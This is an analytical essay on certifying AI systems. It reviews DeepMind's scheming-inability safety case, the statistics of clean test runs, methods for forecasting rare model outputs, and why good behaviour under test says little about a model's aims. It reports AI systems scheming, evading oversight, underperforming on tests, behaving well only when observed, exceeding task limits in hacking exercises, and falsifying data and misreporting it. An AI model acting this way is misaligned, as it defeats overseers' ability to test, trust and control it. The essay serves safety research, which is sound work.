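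Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format itself is partly to blame. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will find some. Leveson's remedy for this confirmation bias is to set out to show that the system is unsafe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly worries that writing safety cases for AI has bad effects on how researchers think, and he would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

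Assurance 2.0 partly answers this criticism by making authors look for defeaters as they write, but the resulting file looks the same whether they search thoroughly or half-heartedly. A person who sets out to show that a system is unsafe is also biased, and may be satisfied with weak objections. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves worry that excessive caution leads to the rejection of good systems. Leveson's remedy seems right when the person writing the case wants to release the system, because that bias needs a counterweight. But critics can be wrong too, so somebody still has to judge their objections on the merits.

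### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published one of the few detailed safety cases for a real general AI, the large language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case addressed the danger of scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it had such aims. This is an inability claim, and it avoids the much harder job of establishing what the model's aims are.

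The argument has two branches. First, DeepMind claims that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, so that its overseers don't notice what it is doing. The other is at least basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and the setting it is running in. Second, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, citing tests in which it did badly at tasks that require them. If both claims are true, the conclusion follows.

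Testing for two abilities gives DeepMind some protection, since an error in the stealth tests wouldn't matter if the model lacked situational awareness. But this only works if a model needs both abilities to cause harm. If stealth alone were enough, a model could fail every awareness test and still be dangerous. So the safety argument depends heavily on its first branch, which rests on general reasoning about oversight and threats.

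Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, and called the case unusually explicit about its possible defeaters. As Leveson recommends, they also tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

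### What the terms left open

The top claim was that a "model X", used in a "deployment Y", could not do severe harm even if it had the wrong aims. The paper doesn't define severe harm. In other work, DeepMind describes it as harm on a scale that significantly hurts humanity, but leaves it to society to set the exact threshold. Barrett and colleagues had to choose their own threshold, which was losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

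"Model X" could mean the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. The reviewers described a realistic deployment with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and the people who review the results, and found that DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. "Deployment Y" was internal use, but the paper doesn't specify whether that meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products used by billions of people. A model that edits Android's code could do much more damage than one that helps a few researchers.

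The top claim is also broader than the argument. It covers any severe harm a misaligned model might cause, while the text is mostly about harm through scheming. The claim is worded as "could not", but the abstract uses the weaker "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if DeepMind only meant to illustrate a method. But the model's official documentation cites the case, and a reader could easily take it as a justification for the release.

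### The counter-examples

DeepMind set the bar at top human-level stealth by analogy with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill to do either. One box in its diagram states the premise flatly, that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper.

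They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the cost in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a change without needing to hide anything, and the normal checks did not stop it.

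The Knight Capital loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so by their definition it isn't severe harm. But CrowdStrike refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it. DeepMind could fairly reply that both were accidents, and that a saboteur who relied on careless checking would often be caught. The reviewers' longer discussion also mentions the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader concealed enormous bets. That is a closer parallel because the trader was deliberately evading oversight. It suggests that a person can evade oversight without being among the world's best at it.

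The reviewers also described ways for a model to cause severe harm without either ability. For instance, a Google engineer might give a coding assistant too much access and approve a change that later brings down cloud services for hospitals and airlines. Stealth and awareness would make such a disaster more likely. DeepMind could narrow its top claim to cover only scheming, which would exclude accidents like this. The narrower claim would be easier to defend but less useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

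### Moderate support for one claim, weak support for another

Barrett and colleagues then asked how much more likely the test results were if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They gave their ratings in words rather than numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count separately.

They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the kind of stealth that would matter in real use. Similarly, they found moderate support for the claim that current models don't reliably do what the situational awareness tests measure, but only weak support for the claim that the models lack basic situational awareness in deployment. The safety case depends on the broader claim in each pair.

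The gap arises because a model can fail a test of an ability it has. It may be bad at using the test's tools, give up too soon, or show the ability only when it can build up notes over many sessions. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one task, so the reviewers thought the suite contained about three distinct tests. Eleven independent failures would have been strong evidence, but one shared weakness could explain nine of them. Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim.

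A dangerous model could therefore have passed in at least three ways. It could have done badly on purpose, had abilities that depended on tools or memory missing from the tests, or been able to do harm without the tested abilities. DeepMind had acknowledged the first of these and noted that its human baselines were few and noisy. The reviewers list 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already identified. DeepMind wrote that its case would still hold for the near future, but it didn't estimate the risk from any of those 10 or explain why the risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, those 10 are neither refuted nor properly accepted, so the case isn't finished.

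DeepMind deserves credit for writing down the ten limitations, since many developers don't publish enough for anyone to find even one. But a list of limitations at the end of a paper can make readers trust it more without changing the conclusion. To judge this list, a reader can ask whether any of the ten could have stopped DeepMind from making the claim.

### Three counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases, each challenging something the argument depends on. The first is that DeepMind hasn't justified relying on its tests. A model aware enough to recognise a test could also hide its awareness, so taking a bad score at face value assumes part of what the test was meant to show. They add that when a system could cause severe harm, safety engineers often have to show that its probability of failure is around one in a billion, and no known method can show this through external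 testing alone. They would also want other kinds of evidence, such as formal analysis or operating experience.

The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind's argument requires AI systems to be overseen at least as well as employees, but its paper doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly. An AI works faster than a person and can produce more than anyone can read, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. DeepMind's own tests had found that models could sway people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. If the model helps write the monitoring software, it may also weaken the oversight that the argument assumes.

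The third is that no set of tests on a model is enough without evidence about the organisation that runs it. The company may update the model after testing it, the testing software may have faults, and managers under commercial pressure may relax the safeguards. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, companies have to provide assurance about their processes as well as their products.

The reviewers' counter-cases argue that DeepMind hasn't shown Gemini 2.5 Pro to be safe. They don't show, or claim to show, that the model was dangerous. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby described a counter-case as an argument for the opposite of the top claim. That conclusion is much stronger than the reviewers' and much harder to reach. The third counter-case would succeed against any safety case that consisted only of test results, whether or not the model was safe. A reviewer who concludes that no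 model has been shown to be safe gives a certifier no way to tell safe models from unsafe ones.

The reviewers partly avoid this by listing what a developer should supply, including a definition of the system, a record of hazards, and an estimate of each remaining risk with a reason for accepting it. DeepMind could provide most of these. The demand for something close to one-in-a-billion assurance is harder, because nobody knows how to meet it for a large language model. If a use requires that level of assurance, the certifier should refuse the certificate, however well the developer writes its argument.

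The review is also weak evidence for Assurance 2.0 as a method. Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped devise it. The team noticed many of the problems and saw that the case was incomplete on their first reading, before the structured analysis began. Members with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. The two people who formally weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable for their own understanding but its outputs "not directly useful". An experienced engineer with no particular method might have found many of the same problems. But the method did give the team a rule for handling them, which is that an unresolved defeater leaves the top claim unsupported, however reasonable the rest of the paper seems.

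### Whether AI developers have borrowed the right thing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think the trouble starts earlier, because AI developers begin their safety cases too late. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they scrap the system. AI researchers have mostly written about safety cases for a finished model that a company wants to release. Feakins et al. argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the danger, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. A developer whose only evidence is that tests of the finished model found nothing wrong is missing most of the argument.

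Feakins and colleagues also find basic mistakes in the arguments themselves. One published template for AI cites evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports that claim. Barrett and colleagues found the same omission in DeepMind's case. Feakins and colleagues fear that safety cases written this way could become "paper safety", in which people fill in documents to confirm what they already believe. They don't think AI researchers intend this, and they praise the rigour of the testing. They object that the researchers justify safety cases by pointing to the record of other industries while leaving out many of the practices that may have produced it.

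This is a good argument against borrowing the reputation of safety cases, but their remedy, a full record of design decisions, would tell a reviewer less about an AI than about an aircraft. An engineer can calculate how a thicker wing spar changes the load the wing can bear, but no AI developer can calculate how a change in the training data will alter a model's aims. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from older industries may not transfer. A record would still help answer simpler questions, such as whether the company removed information about weapons from the training data, or whether anyone changed the model after the tests.

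They also object to AI researchers' suggestion that reviewers should weigh a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They say that bodies such as Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither point shows that the idea wouldn't work for AI. The ministry had also accepted the Nimrod safety case, and the failure there was that people were unwilling to argue, as a risk case would, that the aircraft might be dangerous.

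### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is very little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, as Buhl and colleagues conceded while recommending them for AI. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in one standard notation, but that figure doesn't measure how many crashes the safety cases prevented. Serious accidents are rare, and governments tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, along with new inspectors and rules, when people are also more fearful. If accidents then become rarer, it is hard to know which change was responsible. Researchers faced the same problem with the heart drug trials, but they had 55 comparable trials to count.

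The evidence for the newer methods comes largely from people who use or sell them. Bloomfield and Rushby report "some success" in training engineers and managers, and think that older kinds of safety case worked well for traditional systems but poorly for machine learning. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical equipment, used an eliminative method for its 2018 certification after years of conventional safety cases that had satisfied its auditors. The company concluded that doubting its own argument made the case "more honest". That is believable, and it raises some concern about the earlier cases, but it is one company's opinion of its own work.

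Without waiting for accidents, researchers could test whether a given method helps reviewers find errors in safety cases. They could take finished cases, introduce known errors, such as leaving out a hazard or citing a test of the wrong version, and count how many the reviewers find with and without the method. They would also have to include some sound cases to see how often the reviewers reject those. The result wouldn't show that safety cases save lives, since a manager can ignore an error that a reviewer finds. But it would show how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reject sound cases, and a certifier needs both rates before treating a reviewer's approval as evidence.

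## How much safety a run of clean tests can show

The refusal list for the coding agent requires 2,000 test sessions without a single attempt to enter a forbidden computer. Suppose the agent passes. A safe agent would pass, but an agent that attempts a break-in once in every 10,000 sessions would also have an 82% chance of passing. At a million sessions a day, the second agent would make about 100 attempts a day.

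### The rule of three

Suppose the agent attempts a break-in with probability p in each session, and that what happens in one session has no bearing on any other. The chance of n clean sessions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Large values of p make a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against them. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value that would have produced such a good result less than 5% of the time, so the highest value they can't rule out satisfies

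(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day, though the system may never fail at all. To bring the bound down to one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean tests.

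The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It isn't the chance that the rate is below the bound, because that also depends on how likely such a rate was before the tests. A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

For the coding agent, 2,000 clean sessions give an upper bound of 1 in 667 on the risk of an attempted break-in per session. If the agent had attempted three break-ins and the team had explained all three away, the correct bound would have been about 1 in 260. Both are far above what the certificate's claim requires at a million sessions a day, which is a risk of costly break-ins below one in 365 billion per session. Showing that by counting would take about 1.1 trillion clean sessions, or 3,000 years of use by every customer. The company could need fewer because most attempts would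 fail or do little damage. If only one attempt in 1,000 led to a loss above $1 million, 1.1 billion clean sessions would be enough, but the company would need evidence for that rate.

Counting clean tests works well for modest claims. A company needs 3,000 clean conversations to show that its assistant is rude to fewer than one customer in 1,000.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

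Aviation engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

Suppose an observer with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for t hours without failing. Under one model of that ignorance, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). A program that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For an even chance of a billion more clean hours, the observer must already have seen a billion, which takes about 114,000 years.

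An engineer might object that no assessor starts out so ignorant. Littlewood and Strigini tried starting from a more favourable opinion and found that the final confidence then came almost entirely from that opinion. An assessor who will test for only 1,000 hours, but wants even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failing, essentially has to believe in those odds beforehand. The test report will then look like evidence for a conclusion the assessor already held.

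Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. A single failure would still be too little data to estimate the failure rate with any precision.

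Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem, because the common bugs show up first and each further improvement takes longer than the last. Butler and Finelli took a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as its developers removed the first six bugs. Extending the trend, they calculated that the developers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

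An AI company can run thousands of copies of its model at once, which gives it a large advantage over an aircraft maker. Butler and Finelli calculated that fast testing could verify the aviation target in 16 days for a system that received only one input a month and could process each in a tenth of a second. If a test session with the coding agent costs $1, a large AI company can afford the $3 million for three million sessions, but the 1.1 trillion sessions would cost $1.1 trillion.

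In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever set a fixed limit on what testing can show. They wrote that computers had become fast enough for much longer tests, but that this moved the doubt to the test equipment and to the "oracle", which decides whether a run failed. For the coding agent, the oracle is the program that reads the logs. If it misses one attempt in ten at random, the bound rises only from 3/n to 3.3/n. But if it can't detect one kind of attempt at all, clean sessions are no evidence about that kind, however many there are. And if it wrongly flags one session in 10,000, it will raise 300 false alarms in a run of three million, and someone will have to decide whether each was a real attempt.

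### Stating only the part of a prior that an assessor can defend

Since testing leaves so much to prior opinion, the way an assessor states that opinion matters. Statisticians express it as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests begin. Nobody has a carefully formed opinion about every possible rate, so in practice an assessor picks a convenient curve, and its shape can determine the result.

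With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor doesn't have to specify a full prior curve. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops a version in which the assessor states a single point, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million." The calculation then uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those consistent with this statement.

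Suppose the company can defend that statement about the coding agent on grounds other than the tests. The worst prior then puts 90% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly one in a million. The other 10% could be on any higher rate, so the worst case before any testing is an agent that fails every time. The chance of failure in the next session is then 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%.

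Now the agent completes 10,000 clean sessions. An agent that always failed would have failed in the first one, so that possibility disappears. The worst remaining possibility is an agent that fails about once in 10,000 sessions, which is seldom enough to have a 37% chance of surviving the tests and often enough to do harm afterwards. An agent at one in a million would have survived 99% of the time. Weighting each possibility by its chance of producing the clean run gives

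(0.9 × 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.37 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.0000049.

The worst-case chance of failure in the next session has fallen from 10% to about five in a million. The same calculation for other starting opinions gives:

| Confidence in the claim | Claimed failure rate | Worst case before testing | Worst case after 10,000 clean sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 50% | 29 in a million |
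| 90% | 1 in a million | 10% | 4.9 in a million |
| 90% | 1 in a billion | 10% | 3.9 in a million |
| 99% | 1 in a million | 1% | 1.4 in a million |

Making the claim a thousand times stronger at the same confidence barely changes the result, while cutting the doubt from 10% to 1% improves it far more. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) makes the same point about aircraft. If engineers are 99% sure that a new type of aircraft has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per flight, and certain that the chance is no worse than one in 1,000, the worst-case risk on the next flight is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the figure on the certificate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the certificate is wrong.

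Clean operation reduces this risk slowly. In another of their examples, an assessor who is 80% confident in a failure rate of one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 clean uses before accepting even one in 10,000 as the worst case. The 2011 paper concedes that the method's conservatism "can be very unforgiving".

Later researchers have extended the method. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses it to find the lowest confidence in a claim across all permitted priors. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

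The weak point is the 90%. A hopeful assessor can inflate one number as easily as a whole curve, and nobody has records of how often safety claims about general AIs have turned out to be false. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect such records for their own industries. Without them, the method's main benefit is that a reviewer can see exactly which opinion the result depends on and ask where it came from. (The chance that the whole safety argument is flawed comes up again when somebody has to decide whether to certify.)

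### Four assumptions that fail for a general AI

The rule of three and the basic form of conservative Bayesian inference both assume that tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same. Their results cover only the conditions included in the tests. With a general AI, it is hard to meet these assumptions or to test all the relevant conditions, even if the model never detects that it is being tested. A model that does detect testing can make the number of clean tests worthless as evidence of safety, as the next section explains.

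**Independence.** Few companies write 10,000 test sessions from scratch. They might write 100 scenarios and have a language model produce 100 variations of each. If the agent treats all the variations of a scenario alike, the company has run only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two, but the company can't tell where from the results, because 10,000 passes look the same in either case. Barrett and colleagues found this problem in DeepMind's awareness tests, most of which were variations on one task. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for possible correlation in conservative Bayesian inference, so an assessor needn't assume independence, but a clean run is then weaker evidence of safety.

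**Resemblance to real use.** Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the system will meet in operation. They add that nobody knows how to calculate the failure rate in one setting from the rate measured in another. An engineer can load a bridge beyond its normal traffic and infer that it will carry ordinary lorries, because the strain rises smoothly with the load. But software fails on particular combinations of inputs, so success on a hard one doesn't guarantee success on an easy one.

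Suppose one real session in 1,000 involves a file that contains hostile instructions, and the agent obeys them 10% of the time. If the company's tests contain no such files, the agent could pass a billion tests and still fail in one real session in 10,000. Sampling the tests from real customers' sessions helps a good deal. But customers change how they use the agent as they learn what it can do, and attackers look for whatever the tests left out.

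A count of clean tests applies only to the version that the company tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse without limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run in which the fix causes no failure. A company that retrains its model every month would therefore need three million new clean tests every month to keep claiming a failure rate below one in a million.

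The company could argue that its earlier versions were all safe, so the next one probably is too. Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar argument about development methods. If we start from ignorance and see n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine safe versions, that leaves a one-in-eleven chance that the tenth is unsafe. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the tenth version resembles the others and that the company knows the first nine were safe.

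**Conditions that nobody imagined.** In October 1960 an American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack. It had detected the moon rising over Norway. The engineers had not considered the moon when they designed the system, and people who overlook a condition when they write a program will also overlook it when they write the tests. Passing a thousand more tests with simulated attacks and quiet nights would have made the radar look more reliable without exposing the fault.

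Recording a month of real signals would have exposed it, because the moon would have risen during that month even if no engineer had thought to test for it. This is the best argument for testing an AI on ordinary use, or running it where its mistakes can do no harm, before relying on it. Such testing doesn't help with conditions that have yet to occur. The coding agent will encounter programming tools that nobody has written yet and instructions from other companies' agents that don't exist yet. Its makers can at least have it stop and ask a person when a task looks unlike anything in its tests, though they would then have to test how reliably it notices such tasks.

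### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A count of clean tests leaves out how likely the model was to fail each one. Refusing a dangerous request counts as a success whether the model had one chance in ten of complying or one in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured that chance for each request and used it to predict what would happen with many more requests.

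A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words as it writes, so researchers can often calculate how likely it is to give a particular forbidden answer, even if it never does. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, called this the elicitation probability. The request with the highest elicitation probability in a sample of 1,000 is roughly a one-in-1,000 request. To predict the elicitation probability of a one-in-100,000 request, they converted each probability p to the score −log(−log p), fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of requests, and extended the line. Statistical theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, because under fairly general conditions the extremes of a large sample follow one of a few standard patterns.

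The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, so they could make a forecast from a few hundred and check it against the rest. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes and models, they came that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

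These are good results for such small samples, but the misses were large. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. That is reassuring for a model that gets 90,000 requests, but less so for one that gets billions, where tiny probabilities add up.

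Most of the tests also used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained the key information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

They also tried the method on misaligned choices. They gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, each for a job such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts were more accurate here, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do with real tools.

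Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their sample, and they drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. They suggest that forecasting for billions of requests "only requires slightly more extrapolation". But in one application their forecasts were too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further. A more basic worry is that the line describes only the kind of request in the sample. If the coding agent misbehaves only when it reads a certain phrase, and no sampled session contains anything like it, the ten highest scores will come from an unrelated kind of failure, and the line through them can't be used to forecast failures caused by the phrase.

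Wu and Hilton, working for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, took on a harder version of the problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, since both give zero failures in any practical test. Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate such probabilities without waiting for a failure. They studied the deliberately simple case of how often, over a given range of inputs, a model would choose one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its most likely next output.

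One approach searches for inputs that make the model produce the token, then corrects for how rare those inputs are. Another splits each input's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text, into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs yield a million artificial cases. This second method is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested both approaches on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The search often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, because the parts aren't really independent. Underestimating is much worse for a certifier, since an estimate of zero could justify certifying an unsafe system, while an overestimate would at most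 lead to refusing a safe one.

Parulekar and Liu's own method replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten survives each round and the token appears after nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method was more accurate than recombination in models with one and four layers, and nearly tied with it in a two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it leans towards higher estimates.

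These results are still far from enough to support a certificate. The models had at most four layers, whereas commercial models have dozens, and the event was the output of a single token. A break-in by the coding agent would involve thousands of tokens and several tools. The new method also relies on a simplified description of how activations vary, and errors in that description bias its estimates. Researchers can measure that bias only when they already know the true probability.

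### Asking less of the model

Littlewood and Strigini also suggested designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British regulators did something like this at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s, as Bishop and colleagues describe. The computer system that shuts down the reactor was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the computer. Testing after the plant was licensed supported the weaker figure. By the calculation in the 2011 paper, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to show a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 with 99% confidence.

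The coding company could likewise put its agent behind a barrier that blocks connections to any computer not on the customer's list. Testing the two separately and multiplying their failure rates gives the right combined rate only if they fail independently. If the agent attempts a break-in once in 10,000 sessions and the barrier lets through one connection in 10,000, multiplying gives one in 100 million. The real rate would be higher if the agent attempts break-ins mostly on badly configured networks, where the barrier is also most likely to fail.

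Butler and Finelli warn against assuming that failures are independent in systems that run several versions of a program and take a majority vote. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. A modest amount of testing may not reveal this. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures are about 1,000 times more common than independence implies, but a tester who watched for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure.

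The company can avoid the assumption by testing the barrier against an agent that is already trying to get through, such as the versions it trained to attempt break-ins. Suppose the real agent makes no attempt in 10,000 sessions, and the barrier then stops all of 10,000 attempts by the trained versions. Each result gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. Multiplying them gives a bound of 9 break-ins in 100 million sessions, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Counting break-ins directly would take about 33 million clean sessions to show the same rate. The result depends on the trained versions making the same kinds of attempt, on the same kinds of network, as the real agent would. Even then, the bound is about 33,000 times too high for the certificate's claim, before allowing for break-ins that cost less than $1 million. The company would have to add more barriers or certify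 something weaker.

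## What good behaviour under test says about a system's aims

Anyone who relies on a count of clean sessions assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way if nobody had been testing it. Suppose the coding agent picked up an aim of its own in training, such as getting into as many computers as it can, and pursues it only in sessions that don't look like tests. It would pass the company's 2,000 sessions as easily as a safe agent.

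Suppose that before testing, the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent has the intended aims. It thinks there is a 15% chance that the agent breaks into computers in one session in 100, whether or not it is being tested, and a 5% chance that it breaks in only when it sees no sign of a test. Test sessions without a break-in change these probabilities as follows.

| Clean sessions | Intended aims | Breaks in regardless of testing | Breaks in only outside tests |
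|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 100 | 88.4% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 94.1% | under 0.001% | 5.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 94.1% | 0% | 5.9% |

The first thousand tests are worth running because they cut the total risk from 20% to 5.9%. But the whole reduction comes from ruling out an agent that misbehaves openly. The chance that the agent behaves well only under test rises slightly, and the next 999,000 tests don't change it, because both remaining hypotheses predict a pass and the likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1.

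Real models don't recognise every test. If the agent recognised 90% of tests and broke in during one in 100 of the rest, it would have about a 14% chance of getting through 2,000 test sessions without breaking in. If it recognised 99.9%, its chance would be 98%. In effect, only the unrecognised tests count, so the company has run 200 useful tests in the first case and two in the second.

An agent could behave this way without any plan to deceive. Training rewards good behaviour in the situations it covers, so a model may learn to be careful in those situations but not in general. Such a model passes tests that resemble its training. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the settings tested.

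### Four hopeful inferences

A language model can discuss ethics, describe itself and explain its decisions, so someone who wants to certify it can look to these for other signs of its aims. But what they infer from any of them may be wrong.

A model can explain why it is wrong to read a stranger's email without caring about privacy. An agent with bad aims would need to know the rules at least as well as a safe one to pass an ethics exam, so a good mark has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that the model's internals indicated it was aware that the actions were transgressive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar finding by Britain's AI Security Institute in simulated hacking exercises. In a subset of runs that were especially likely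 to go wrong, Astra always considered the limits of the task in its reasoning, yet it often went on to attack targets beyond them. Such attacks did become rarer when the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet, falling from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. To infer that a model shares a value, a certifier needs cases where the model understands the value, would gain by violating it, and has neither an explicit rule nor an apparent examiner to restrain it.

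The certifier could also ask the agent about its motives. But developers train models in how to talk about themselves, so a reassuring answer may reflect only that training. Models also give false accounts of their own work. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. That rate is low (its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100), but Astra repeated the false claims or withheld a correction when answering some follow-up questions. A model's account of its motives is evidence only if a model with bad motives would be less likely to give the same account. The company could check this by training versions of the agent with known bad aims and counting how many admit to them.

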